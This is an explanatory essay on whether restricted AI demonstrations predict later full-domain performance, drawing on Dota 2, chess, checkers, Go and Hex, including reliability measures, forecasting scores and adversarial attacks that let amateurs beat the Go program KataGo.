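# What Narrow Early Demonstrations Predict About Later Full-Domain AI Performance

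## What does a restricted AI demonstration show, and what does it leave open?

AI researchers often show a new system first on a reduced version of a task, such as a board game on a smaller board or poker with two players instead of a full table. A *restricted demonstration* is a public success at a version of a task from which someone has removed content, players, conditions or difficulty. The *full domain* is the task as skilled people do it under their usual rules and conditions. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to decide how much a restricted success should change expectations about the full domain.

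The video game Dota 2 shows why it is hard to forecast from a restricted demonstration. On August 11, 2017, the AI company OpenAI announced, in a post titled *Dota 2*, that its bot had beaten several of the world's best professionals one against one. Ordinary Dota pits two teams of five against each other, and players choose from about a hundred characters and hundreds of items. OpenAI named a team of five bots as its next step, and five days later its *More on Dota 2* described the team game as "an ocean of complexity". A forecaster that week had little evidence for judging whether a similar result in the team game was one year away or twenty. Vice's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Bot Defeats Top Dota 2 Player at the International* called the match both very far from a real game of five against five and a proof of concept for AI in complex environments. Both judgments were reasonable, but neither was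 a forecast of how bots would do in the team game.

To use such cases as evidence, we have to look at what happened afterwards. *Follow-through* is a later success in the full domain, judged by the same standard as the restricted demonstration. The *lag* is the time between the two. A demonstration with no follow-through so far is an *open case*, even if people gave up on it long ago.

### How the systems learn and look ahead

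Whether a win in a restricted setting extends to the full domain depends partly on how the system achieved it. Many game-playing systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. The 2017 Dota bot earned reward for winning and for simpler things such as staying healthy.

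The bot trained through *self-play*, improving by playing against copies of itself. Its opponents therefore got stronger as it did, whereas a system that only imitates recorded games has trouble playing better than its examples. OpenAI reported that the bot went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals in about a month. But a system trained this way practices only against what its copies happen to do. One professional beat an early version by buying a particular item unusually early, and OpenAI then added that purchase to the bot's training.

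A program that wins by exhaustive *search* on a small board may run out of computing time on a large one. Before it moves, such a program works through the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of valid moves as around 35 in chess and 250 in Go, so looking one move and one reply ahead means checking about 1,200 sequences in chess and 62,500 in Go. The paper's Dota system chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at an average step, and a game contained about 20,000 steps.

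Lookahead is even harder under *imperfect information*, where players cannot see everything that matters. Chess players both see the whole board, but poker players cannot see each other's hands, so a poker program has to consider all the cards an opponent might hold and what an opponent could learn from its bets.

### What a restriction can remove

Restrictions come in five kinds, and one demonstration can have several of them at once:

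- Less content: OpenAI's later five-a-side system, OpenAI Five, could play 17 of Dota's 117 heroes.
- Fewer players: the 2017 bot faced one opponent and had no teammates.
- An easier interface: AlphaStar, a program that the AI company DeepMind built for the strategy game StarCraft II, received lists of units and their attributes instead of a picture of the screen.
- Easier conditions: in the 2017 Dota match, as Kotaku reported, destroying one tower or killing the opponent twice was enough to win.
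- A lower bar for reliability: one victory on a stage counts as a success, although ordinary use may call for thousands in a row.

The size of a restriction is hard to judge from its description. Seventeen heroes out of 117 is about 15 percent of the content. But two teams of five different heroes can line up in about 4.9 million ways with a pool of 17, and in about 22 quadrillion ways with a pool of 117. By that measure, the restricted game contained less than a billionth of the full one. That probably overstates the gap, since a system that learns general habits doesn't need to see every line-up in training. A forecaster can't tell from either number how much work remains.

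In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan pointed out that the one-hero version of the game is easier because the system has to understand only one character and the same learned policy can play both sides. His rule of thumb was to assume that anything the developers do not mention or show does not yet work. He did not hold the restrictions against the project, since nobody should make a problem harder before knowing whether it is solvable.

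Developers leave some things out of a demonstration to save money or effort. Berner and colleagues gave their system data arrays instead of pixels because drawing every frame of every training game would have made computing many times more expensive, and because they wanted to study planning, not vision. They also dropped a few items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid technical complexity. Routine engineering may later fill such a gap, but the gap may also hide something the method cannot do, and outsiders usually can't tell which until somebody tries to fill it.

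Reliability is easy to overlook because a lack of it may not be visible in a demonstration. After the 2017 stage match, the game's publisher offered 50 prizes to audience members who could beat the bot, and according to htxt, players had claimed all 50 by the end of the night. OpenAI described three families of exploits that players found in over 1,000 games at the event. In one, players lured a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell. The bot did beat professionals, but those games showed how it performed against people who were mostly playing normal Dota.

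The same gap appears in AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs scores 0.64. If those runs are independent, it succeeds ten times in a row only about 35 percent of the time.

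METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete with a given probability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a headline figure for 50 percent and another for 80 percent. METR does not publish a figure for 99 percent, the level of reliability that matters most in many jobs. That level is the hardest to measure because it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

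### When does a task count as done?

All of this assumes that people agree on what the full domain is, and often they don't. OpenAI wrote that it had added no simplifications of its own to one-on-one Dota, a format that some tournaments use. The 2017 bot was close to a full-domain success if the domain is the smaller one-on-one game, but it left out almost all of Dota as teams play it. The argument continued after OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs), the genre that includes Dota, lists the small pool of heroes as the major limit of OpenAI Five and aims for the "full" game.

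AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in December 2018, but critics objected that it could see the whole map at once and give commands with inhuman speed and accuracy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, expected to settle the objection quickly from the recorded games. He concluded that the speed advantage was probably large enough to matter, but found it surprisingly hard to separate a player's useful commands from nervous clicking, even with every input recorded.

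Whether a lag exists at all can depend on the standard used. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares people and programs on their ability to beat each other. On that measure, AI took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level, and had kept improving for about two years since. But a 2016 survey had asked researchers about a program that beats the best human players when given only a video of the screen, and AlphaStar never worked from video. Levermore (2023) marked this milestone as not achieved in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, published both assessments, which are compatible because they use different standards.

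People also change the standard for success after a machine meets it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the "AI effect", in which people assume a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassify it once a machine succeeds. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) mentions the same complaint about moving goalposts, and the more charitable view that revised tests reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is. Both probably happen. In either case, a test written after its author has seen the result cannot date the achievement, even if it is a better test. If people can choose any standard, they can use the same history to support a short lag between demonstration and full-domain performance, a long lag, or one that has not yet ended.

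The remedy is to write *resolution criteria*, the conditions that decide whether a forecast counts as right, before anyone knows the outcome. The 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) did this for 32 milestones. A robot had to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", which sets a standard for both quality and speed. Another milestone, playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, is less strict than it looks because luck plays a large part in any single tournament. Elon Musk's challenge to the League of Legends world champions, to play his company's Grok 5 in 2026, came with conditions that address the AlphaStar dispute. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, the AI may only look at the monitor through a camera, and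 may not react or click faster than a person.

Outside games, often nobody has written down the full domain. A test has *content validity* if its tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). A restricted demonstration lacks this by design, which does no harm as long as people know what is missing. But *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. If a test's designers never defined "reasoning", a forecaster cannot tell which parts of it the test omits.

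### Who finishes the task?

Once the standard is fixed, a case has three possible outcomes. The same line of work finishes the task, usually with more computing power and many repairs; a different method finishes it; or nobody does.

An early demonstration shouldn't get credit for a later success that came from a different method, though forecasters tend to give it. Early language programs handled tiny vocabularies with hand-written rules, while the systems that now converse freely learned from vast amounts of text. Someone who saw the early programs could have correctly predicted that computers would one day converse, yet wrongly expected more hand-written rules to make this possible. Critics call this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, which means treating a limited early success as proof that the same method will reach the final goal.

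Whether a later system is the "same" as an earlier one or "different" is a matter of judgment. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games* keeps much of OpenAI Five's design, including one network with shared weights for all heroes, and adds tree search and a staged training curriculum, among other things. It seems fair to call that the same line of work. A workable test is whether someone who knew only the first system would have pictured something like the second when imagining a larger, better-engineered version.

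Unfinished cases make it harder to estimate how often restricted demonstrations lead to full-domain performance, and how long that takes. In a hypothetical set of ten demonstrations, six have reached the full domain after an average of four years, and four are still open, one of them after thirty years. The *base rate*, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened, is 60 percent so far. But the four-year average describes only the six that finished, so using it as the typical wait leaves out the slowest cases. If three of the six succeeded with methods other than the one first demonstrated, the base rate for the original approach is only 30 percent. Real collections of cases are also biased toward success, because people remember the demonstrations that led somewhere.

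### Two opposite errors

A forecaster can read too much into a restricted win. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how people hear that an AI system has performed some task and infer that it has a more general competence. This inference usually works for humans. A person who can beat a Dota professional one on one can almost certainly also play in a team, because they learned by playing the whole game. The 2017 bot had learned only one-on-one play, so the same inference doesn't apply to it.

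It is also a mistake to dismiss a win because it was restricted. In July 2018, about a month after first presenting its team-playing system, OpenAI announced that it had lifted several of the system's limits, including a fixed line-up of five heroes. It said many commenters had expected those improvements to take another year. This is the company's account of its own critics, but the dates are public. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR wrote that predictions about software engineering made on January 14 already felt much too conservative a month later. METR's tasks are also restricted, because they are self-contained and automatically graded, unlike most jobs. Knowing this does not help predict how fast results on those tasks will rise.

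Both errors show up in the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33, according to Levermore.

Suppose that 40 percent of restricted demonstrations lead to follow-through within five years. A forecaster who always predicts 95 percent gets a Brier score of 0.54, where lower is better. Always predicting 5 percent scores 0.36, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows the base rate and always predicts 40 percent scores 0.24, which is only slightly better. To do much better than that, a forecaster has to distinguish the demonstrations that will extend from the ones that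 will stall, using what was visible at the time: which restrictions were in place, why the developers chose them, and whether the method could work without them.

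## Did wins on small boards and at fast speeds foretell wins at full chess and Go?

Chess and Go are good tests of whether a restricted win predicts a full one, because people can restrict either game by changing a single number. They can shorten the clock in chess, and in Go they can shrink the board or give the weaker side a head start of several stones. Both games also have ratings and well-documented matches, so the lag between restricted and full wins is easier to date than it was for Dota.

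### Chess: fast games fell first

Computers beat the world champion Garry Kasparov first at blitz chess, in which each player has about five minutes for the whole game, then at rapid chess, with roughly half an hour each, and finally at tournament chess, with two hours or more each.

In 1992 Kasparov played about 35 informal blitz games in Cologne against Fritz, a program for home computers. He lost four, his first losses to a computer, according to Fritz's publisher, ChessBase (2021). In May 1994 Fritz tied with him for first in a Munich blitz tournament with 17 grandmasters, though Kasparov won the playoff. That August the program Chess Genius beat him at rapid chess and knocked him out of a London tournament, The Independent reported. IBM's Deep Blue won one tournament-speed game against him in February 1996 but lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

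The lag was therefore three years from the Munich tie and a little less from the London game. But one six-game match is a weak test. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that the 1997 result does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. It puts the crossover in 2006, when the best program's rating first passed the best human's, which would make the lag twelve years.

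Fast games favor the machine because people and programs choose moves differently. Strong players rely on general ideas about which positions are good, as The Independent's *Chess* explained after Munich, and they need time to check those ideas for tactical mistakes. A program can check thousands of short sequences in a few seconds. Having less time also weakens a program's play, but not as much as it weakens a person's.

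By ChessBase's figures, Fritz performed at a rating above 2,800 in the Munich blitz, but at 2,452 and 2,554 in two ordinary grandmaster tournaments. So fast play raised Fritz's performance rating by roughly 250 points or more. At normal speed, Fritz was about that far behind Kasparov, or somewhat further. With a gap of 250 points, the stronger player scores about four points out of five.

A forecaster could have used that gap to estimate when home computers would catch up. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote that looking one move further ahead raised a chess program's rating by 200 to 300 points. With standard shortcuts, each extra move of lookahead takes about six times as much computing, so closing a gap of 250 to 350 points would take roughly 4 to 25 times as much. If processor power doubles every two years, home computers would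 have caught up between 1999 and 2004. This estimate is crude, but its latest date is only two years before the 2006 crossover. Deep Blue caught up sooner because IBM gave it 480 custom chips.

The computer-chess expert David Levy made a similar forecast in public. He recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that his article "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?" named 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against a reigning champion. Forty years earlier the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted success within ten years. Simon made his prediction before anyone had measured how a program's strength grew with its computing power.

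### Checkers: thirty years after a single win

In 1962 a checkers program by IBM engineer Arthur Samuel won a game against Robert Nealey. The program, an early one that could learn, adjusted how it judged positions partly by playing against itself. IBM presented Nealey as one of the country's foremost players, and many people came to believe that computers had mastered checkers.

The program had played under the full rules, but the evidence was limited to one game against Nealey, who was not among the world's best. He won the rematch the next year. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title.

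Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta started work on another checkers program, Chinook, in 1989. It lost a title match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had dominated the game for decades. Tinsley withdrew from their 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, and Chinook took the title, 32 years after the 1962 match played by Samuel's program. Chinook relied much more than Samuel's program on deep search and stored endgame solutions. Anyone who had asked in 1962 for a longer match against a stronger opponent would have learned within a few years how far Samuel's program had to go.

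### Go: small boards and shrinking handicaps

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go. The game has too many possible moves for exhaustive search, and nobody had found a quick way to calculate who was ahead. Faster processors barely improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, avoids the need to judge positions. The program finishes the game many times with random moves and counts how often each side wins. Schaeffer and two colleagues describe a cycle of four steps in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*:

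1. Follow the tree of moves examined so far down to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the statistics of every position along the path.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

The program repeats this cycle until time runs out. In the first step, it divides its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of visits to the position before the move, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves with few trials. At the end, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, because a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials is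 a safer choice than one with 7 wins in 10.

More computing again made Go programs stronger, and the gains appeared first on small boards. On August 22, 2009, the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a 9-by-9 board instead of the usual 19-by-19. At an event in Taipei in June 2011, programs did worse on larger boards, according to results listed by computer-go.info. The program MoGoTW won all 20 of its games against ten professionals on a 7-by-7 board, but 9 of 30 on a 9-by-9 board. On full boards, four programs together won two of eight games, even with a head start of six stones.

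Fuego's win came a little over six years before a program beat a professional in an even game on the full board. But programs did not master the small board before moving on to the large one. Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote in 2014 that the best programs played as well as the best humans at 9-by-9. Yet Zen, another leading program, lost all ten of its listed 9-by-9 games against professionals in November 2012 and February 2014. In November 2014 a top professional beat four of six programs at 9-by-9 and lost to one, although those programs ran on laptops.

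Handicap games on the full board are better evidence, because they measure how far a program still has to go. These are some of the main results:

| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Head start for program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 stones | Program won |
| July 2010 | Zen | Chou Ping-Chiang | 6 stones | Program won |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi | 5 stones | Program won |
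| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 stones | Program won |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 stones | Program won |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones | Program won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun | 3 stones | Program lost |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | None | Program won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | None | Program won 4–1 |

Extending this trend would have given a more accurate date in 2012 than in 2015, despite the three extra years of data. Between August 2008 and March 2012, the head start fell from nine stones to four, or about 1.4 stones a year. At that rate it would have reached zero in early 2015, about a year before the Lee Sedol match. But programs then stayed at four stones for three years. A line drawn from MoGo's win in August 2008 to March 2015 reaches zero in mid-2020, about four years after the match.

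The calculation assumes that each stone is worth the same at every level of play, as do computer-go.info's graphs. It also uses only a handful of games, against opponents of different strengths. The early trend line probably came close partly by luck, because progress with the original method had slowed and a new method made up the lost time.

### What AlphaGo added

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. The *policy network* identifies moves worth considering, so the search can ignore most others. The *value network* estimates from the position alone who will win, so the program no longer depends only on playing games out to the end. DeepMind trained the system first on records of human games and then through self-play.

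Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting, noted in early 2016 that even without tree search, AlphaGo was stronger than earlier programs that used it. But he thought the resources behind AlphaGo made this slightly less impressive. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project and used far more hardware than any earlier Go team. In DeepMind's tests, adding hardware was enough to move the program from amateur to professional strength. The earlier trend in Go programs came from small teams with ordinary computers, so it could not show what a large company might do if it worked on Go.

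In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to that year, partly because a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

Other teams also caught up quickly. In late 2016 Zen won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, and in 2017 Zen and another program each won both of their even games against Chou Chun-hsun. By then DeepMind had published its method, so we cannot tell from these results when the other teams would have succeeded without it.

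### What people predicted

Forecasts made before AlphaGo's win ranged from about four years to a century. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). Levy, who had been right about chess, expected a program of world-champion strength around 2035, because Go masters often cannot explain why one position is better than another and he did not see how programmers could get that knowledge into a machine. AlphaGo did not need the explanations because it learned from the moves.

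In *Cracking Go*, Hsu predicted in 2007 that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years, and he was close on the date. He expected it to work like Deep Blue, with exhaustive search, better pruning of hopeless lines, and hardware perhaps a million times as fast. A blogger's reply, Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, objected that Monte Carlo methods were obviously more promising, and it was right about the method, at least for search. Scoring Hsu's forecast only on its date would miss that his reason for it was wrong.

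Coulom guessed in March 2014, just after Crazy Stone's win over Yoda, that a win without a handicap might take ten years, but it took less than two. He had invented the leading method and could see that progress had slowed, so his guess was reasonable if no better method was coming. But researchers began testing deep neural networks on Go later in 2014.

Some people made better forecasts. According to Brundage, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Michael Bowling, who knew such milestones from his work on poker programs, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) said that experts had predicted at least another ten years, but Brundage knew of no systematic survey, and the claim that experts were shocked rests on a few quotations.

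Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage extrapolated from ratings DeepMind had published for AlphaGo running on different numbers of graphics processors at two seconds per move. He extended the relation between computing and rating to about five minutes per move, close to match conditions, and got roughly Lee's rating of 3,500. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. This forecast was much easier than Coulom's because AlphaGo already existed and the effect of more computing on its strength was known.

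### A controlled test with Hex

In the history of Go, the method, the hardware and the opponents all changed together. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) kept the method fixed and varied only the board size and the amount of computing. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, using AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns entirely through self-play. He saved copies of the networks during training and had them play each other to work out their ratings. To fix the scale, he matched the best ones against a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9-by-9, and set perfect play at zero. For each board he then found the best rating that a given amount of training could buy. Between the level of random play and perfect play,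 the results fit a simple formula:

rating ≈ 510 × log₁₀(computing) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

Using ten times as many arithmetic operations in training adds about 500 points, and each extra row and column on the board subtracts 430. A system therefore needs about seven times as many operations to reach perfect play each time the board grows by one row and one column.

To test whether results on small boards predict results on large ones, Jones fitted the formula only to results on boards up to a certain size and compared its predictions with results on the larger boards. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank rapidly as he added more small boards to the fit. He found no jumps in performance, though he had wondered whether one might occur once a board was large enough for some new strategic insight to matter.

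In this test, a forecaster learns little about 9-by-9 play from good play on a 5-by-5 board alone. The prediction comes from measuring how fast the required compute rises across several board sizes. It can also show that perfect play on a full-size board may be out of practical reach. Jones could train a perfect 9-by-9 player in about three hours on one graphics card. If each one-step increase in board width kept multiplying the compute by seven, perfect play on a 19-by-19 board would take nearly 300 million times as much, or close to 100,000 years on that card. Nobody has tested the formula that far out, and a system can beat people without playing perfectly.

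Jones also found that training and thinking time can replace each other. With ten times as much training, a 9-by-9 system needed only about a fifteenth of the search during play to keep the same strength. Developers of programs of this kind can therefore make up for a time limit with more training.

He warned that the smooth pattern might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work that found a similar relation between computing and strength in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. That supports part of the formula, but not the part about board size. Even a perfect formula would give only how much computing a result requires. The date of the result depends on when somebody is willing to pay for that computing and whether a more efficient method turns up first.

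### How amateurs beat superhuman programs

By 2017 the best Go programs could beat any professional under normal conditions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, then encircle the surrounding stones. KataGo misjudged the safety of its own surrounding stones until it was too late to save them.

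Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the encircling trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers then added positions of this type to its training. In 2024 a group that included Pelrine, Wang and Gleave tested three defenses: training on such positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, most of them using variations of the same trick.

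Go programmers had seen something similar long before. According to computer-go.info, two of three trainee professionals lost to the program HandTalk in 1995 after giving it a head start of 13 stones. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur far weaker than the trainees, gave a commercial version of HandTalk 20 stones and won, because he had studied its mistakes over many games. The site added that such exploits had become harder since programs adopted Monte Carlo methods.

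AlphaGo met the standard people had set, which was to beat the champion in a match, and these defeats don't change that. But anyone who had predicted a program that no amateur could beat would still have been wrong in 2023, seven years after the Lee Sedol match.

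## What followed the one-hero win at Dota 2?

Dota 2 has far more parts that can be left out than chess or Go. OpenAI's August 2017 bot played a version that left out nearly all of them, and the company restored most of them over the next 20 months.

In the ordinary game, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Each side also has streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, that march toward the enemy. Players earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make their hero stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Before the game starts, the teams take turns picking heroes in a stage called the draft. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

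### One hero on each side

The 2017 bot played only one hero, Shadow Fiend, and only against another Shadow Fiend. In early June it beat a tester who ranked near the bottom 15 percent of players. On July 8 it barely won its first game against a semi-professional who ranked above 99.99 percent of players.

According to OpenAI, the bot won eight of nine games against three professionals on August 7, but all three thought that Sumail, the top one-on-one player, would work out how to beat it. Arteezy, another star, lost 10–0 two days later and agreed. Sumail then lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable, but he won two of three games against the previous day's version, which Arteezy had faced. The professionals were probably right about that version but had not allowed for the effect of another day of training.

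OpenAI did not foresee how it would build a system for the team game. That month it wrote that imitating human players was a well-established place to start, and it had downloaded 5.8 million expert games for this purpose, but its later team system learned to play without them.

### Putting the team game back

In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) presented OpenAI Five, which played five against five under heavy restrictions. Both teams had to use the same five heroes. Players could not use invisibility, place wards to reveal parts of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams normally compete to kill. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier to fetch items, whereas a normal team shared a single courier that enemies could kill. OpenAI expected to lose badly to an amateur team and a semi-professional team, but OpenAI Five won two of its first three games against each.

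The wards, Roshan and a choice of 18 heroes arrived by the next month, the change that many commenters had expected to take another year. This table, based mainly on a list of matches that Berner and colleagues published, shows what followed:

| Date | Opponent | Main restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Dendi, a former world champion | One against one, one hero | Won 2–0 |
| June 2018 | Amateur and semi-professional teams | Five fixed heroes, no wards or Roshan, extra couriers | Won most games |
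| August 5, 2018 | Five strong players, four of them with professional experience | 18 heroes, extra couriers | Won 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret, professionals | 18 heroes, extra couriers | Lost 1–2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Line-ups chosen by a third party | Lost both games |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | Three professional teams | Limited heroes | Won all 10 games |
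| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 17 heroes | Won 2–0 |

All the team games also excluded items that create illusions, which are copies of a hero, or otherwise let a player control several units.

The two losses in late August came at The International, Dota's world championship, just after OpenAI had replaced the extra couriers with a single ordinary one. The extra couriers had kept bringing healing items, so the system's heroes could go on attacking when human players would have had to retreat. The system had trained with the new rule for only six days. Stronger opponents were probably enough to explain the result, without assuming that the extra couriers had been hiding a weakness. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) did not attribute the losses to the courier change, and OpenAI Five had also lost to Team Secret with the extra couriers still in place.

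OpenAI had aimed to beat top professionals at The International with a limited set of heroes as the only restriction. Its system beat OG about eight months after that target date, with illusions still banned.

### Self-play with a detailed reward

Each hero on the team had its own copy of a single neural network. The copies saw nearly the same information and had no separate channel for messages. They played 80 percent of their training games against the latest version of the system and 20 percent against older versions, so that the system could still handle strategies the latest version no longer used. By the OG match, the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

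A system rewarded only at the end of a 45-minute game has difficulty working out which of its thousands of actions mattered. OpenAI therefore used a *shaped reward*, which also gives points for things that usually lead to a win. The system earned 5 points for winning and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. The designers wrote this list from their knowledge of the game and changed it little afterward.

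The points also had to encourage teamwork. If a hero earned ρ by its own actions and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

reward = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is a setting that OpenAI called team spirit. At τ = 0, each hero kept its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five shared equally. Training began with a low value, because a hero learns basic skills faster when its reward depends on what it did itself, and ended at 1.

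Another setting controlled how much weight the system gave future rewards. At the start of training, a reward 46 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one. In June 2018 OpenAI raised the setting during training so that a reward five minutes away counted half as much.

The shaped reward gave the system some human knowledge of Dota, and hand-written rules still controlled its item choices and courier. But the system could learn without the shaped reward, at least up to a point. In a small test with points only for winning or losing, it still learned to beat OpenAI's scripted bot consistently, though it needed much more practice.

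### Surgery, and what the training cost

OpenAI kept changing the rules its system played under, and the game's publisher kept releasing new versions. Engineers normally train a new network from scratch after such changes. OpenAI instead developed methods it called *surgery*, which adapt a trained network to new rules, inputs or sizes while preserving its skill.

The engineers enlarge the network by adding parts that at first have no effect. Suppose one layer produces a list of numbers y, and the next layer computes z = Wy + b. The engineers make y longer and fill the matching new columns of W with zeros. This leaves z the same, so the enlarged network plays as well as the old one. Further training then changes the zeros wherever the new numbers are useful.

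OpenAI tried to introduce new rules gradually, by raising the share of training games that used them from zero to 100 percent. When it instead gave the network immediate control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero, the network misused it. It then adapted its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks, and its skill dropped.

The engineers successfully modified the system more than 20 times in ten months without restarting its training, and the network grew from 43 million to 159 million parameters. They moved the system to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played OG.

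OpenAI measured the computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. It estimated that the one-on-one bot took 8 of these units, the June 2018 team system 11 and the August 5 version 35. Berner and colleagues give about 770 for the system that beat OG, nearly a hundred times as much as the one-on-one bot. These figures count only the updates to the network, which were about 30 percent of the cost of the run.

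After the match, OpenAI trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. It took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, and it won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Once the developers knew what to build, they could train a better system with about a fifth of the computing used in the main run. Surgery had also left OpenAI Five weaker than training from scratch would have, but restarting after every change could have stretched the project from 10 months to 40, by the paper's rough estimate.

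### Four days against the public

Unusual play had defeated the one-on-one bot in 2017, and OpenAI Five's two wins against OG did not show that it could handle such play. OpenAI therefore let anyone play OpenAI Five online from April 18 to 21, 2019, in an event called Arena.

The system played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. But OpenAI counted a game as a win whenever the human team left early, which happened in 3,140 games. Some players quit right after the draft, before the main game began. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0 percent. This lower figure may understate the system's strength, since people mostly quit games they were losing.

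Arena was open to players of every level, so the percentage is weak evidence of how the best teams would have done. The small number of teams that won even once is better evidence, because many people were looking for tricks and few found one that worked. Still, the players had only four days, and no help from an attacking program like the one that exposed KataGo's weakness at Go.

### What researchers and players expected

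In his 2017 post, Irpan guessed that the one-on-one bot used a standard learning algorithm and a shaped reward, and that it involved few breakthroughs. He seems to have been right. He also wrote that existing methods could not solve all of Dota 2, and that he expected large-scale strategy to be the hard part.

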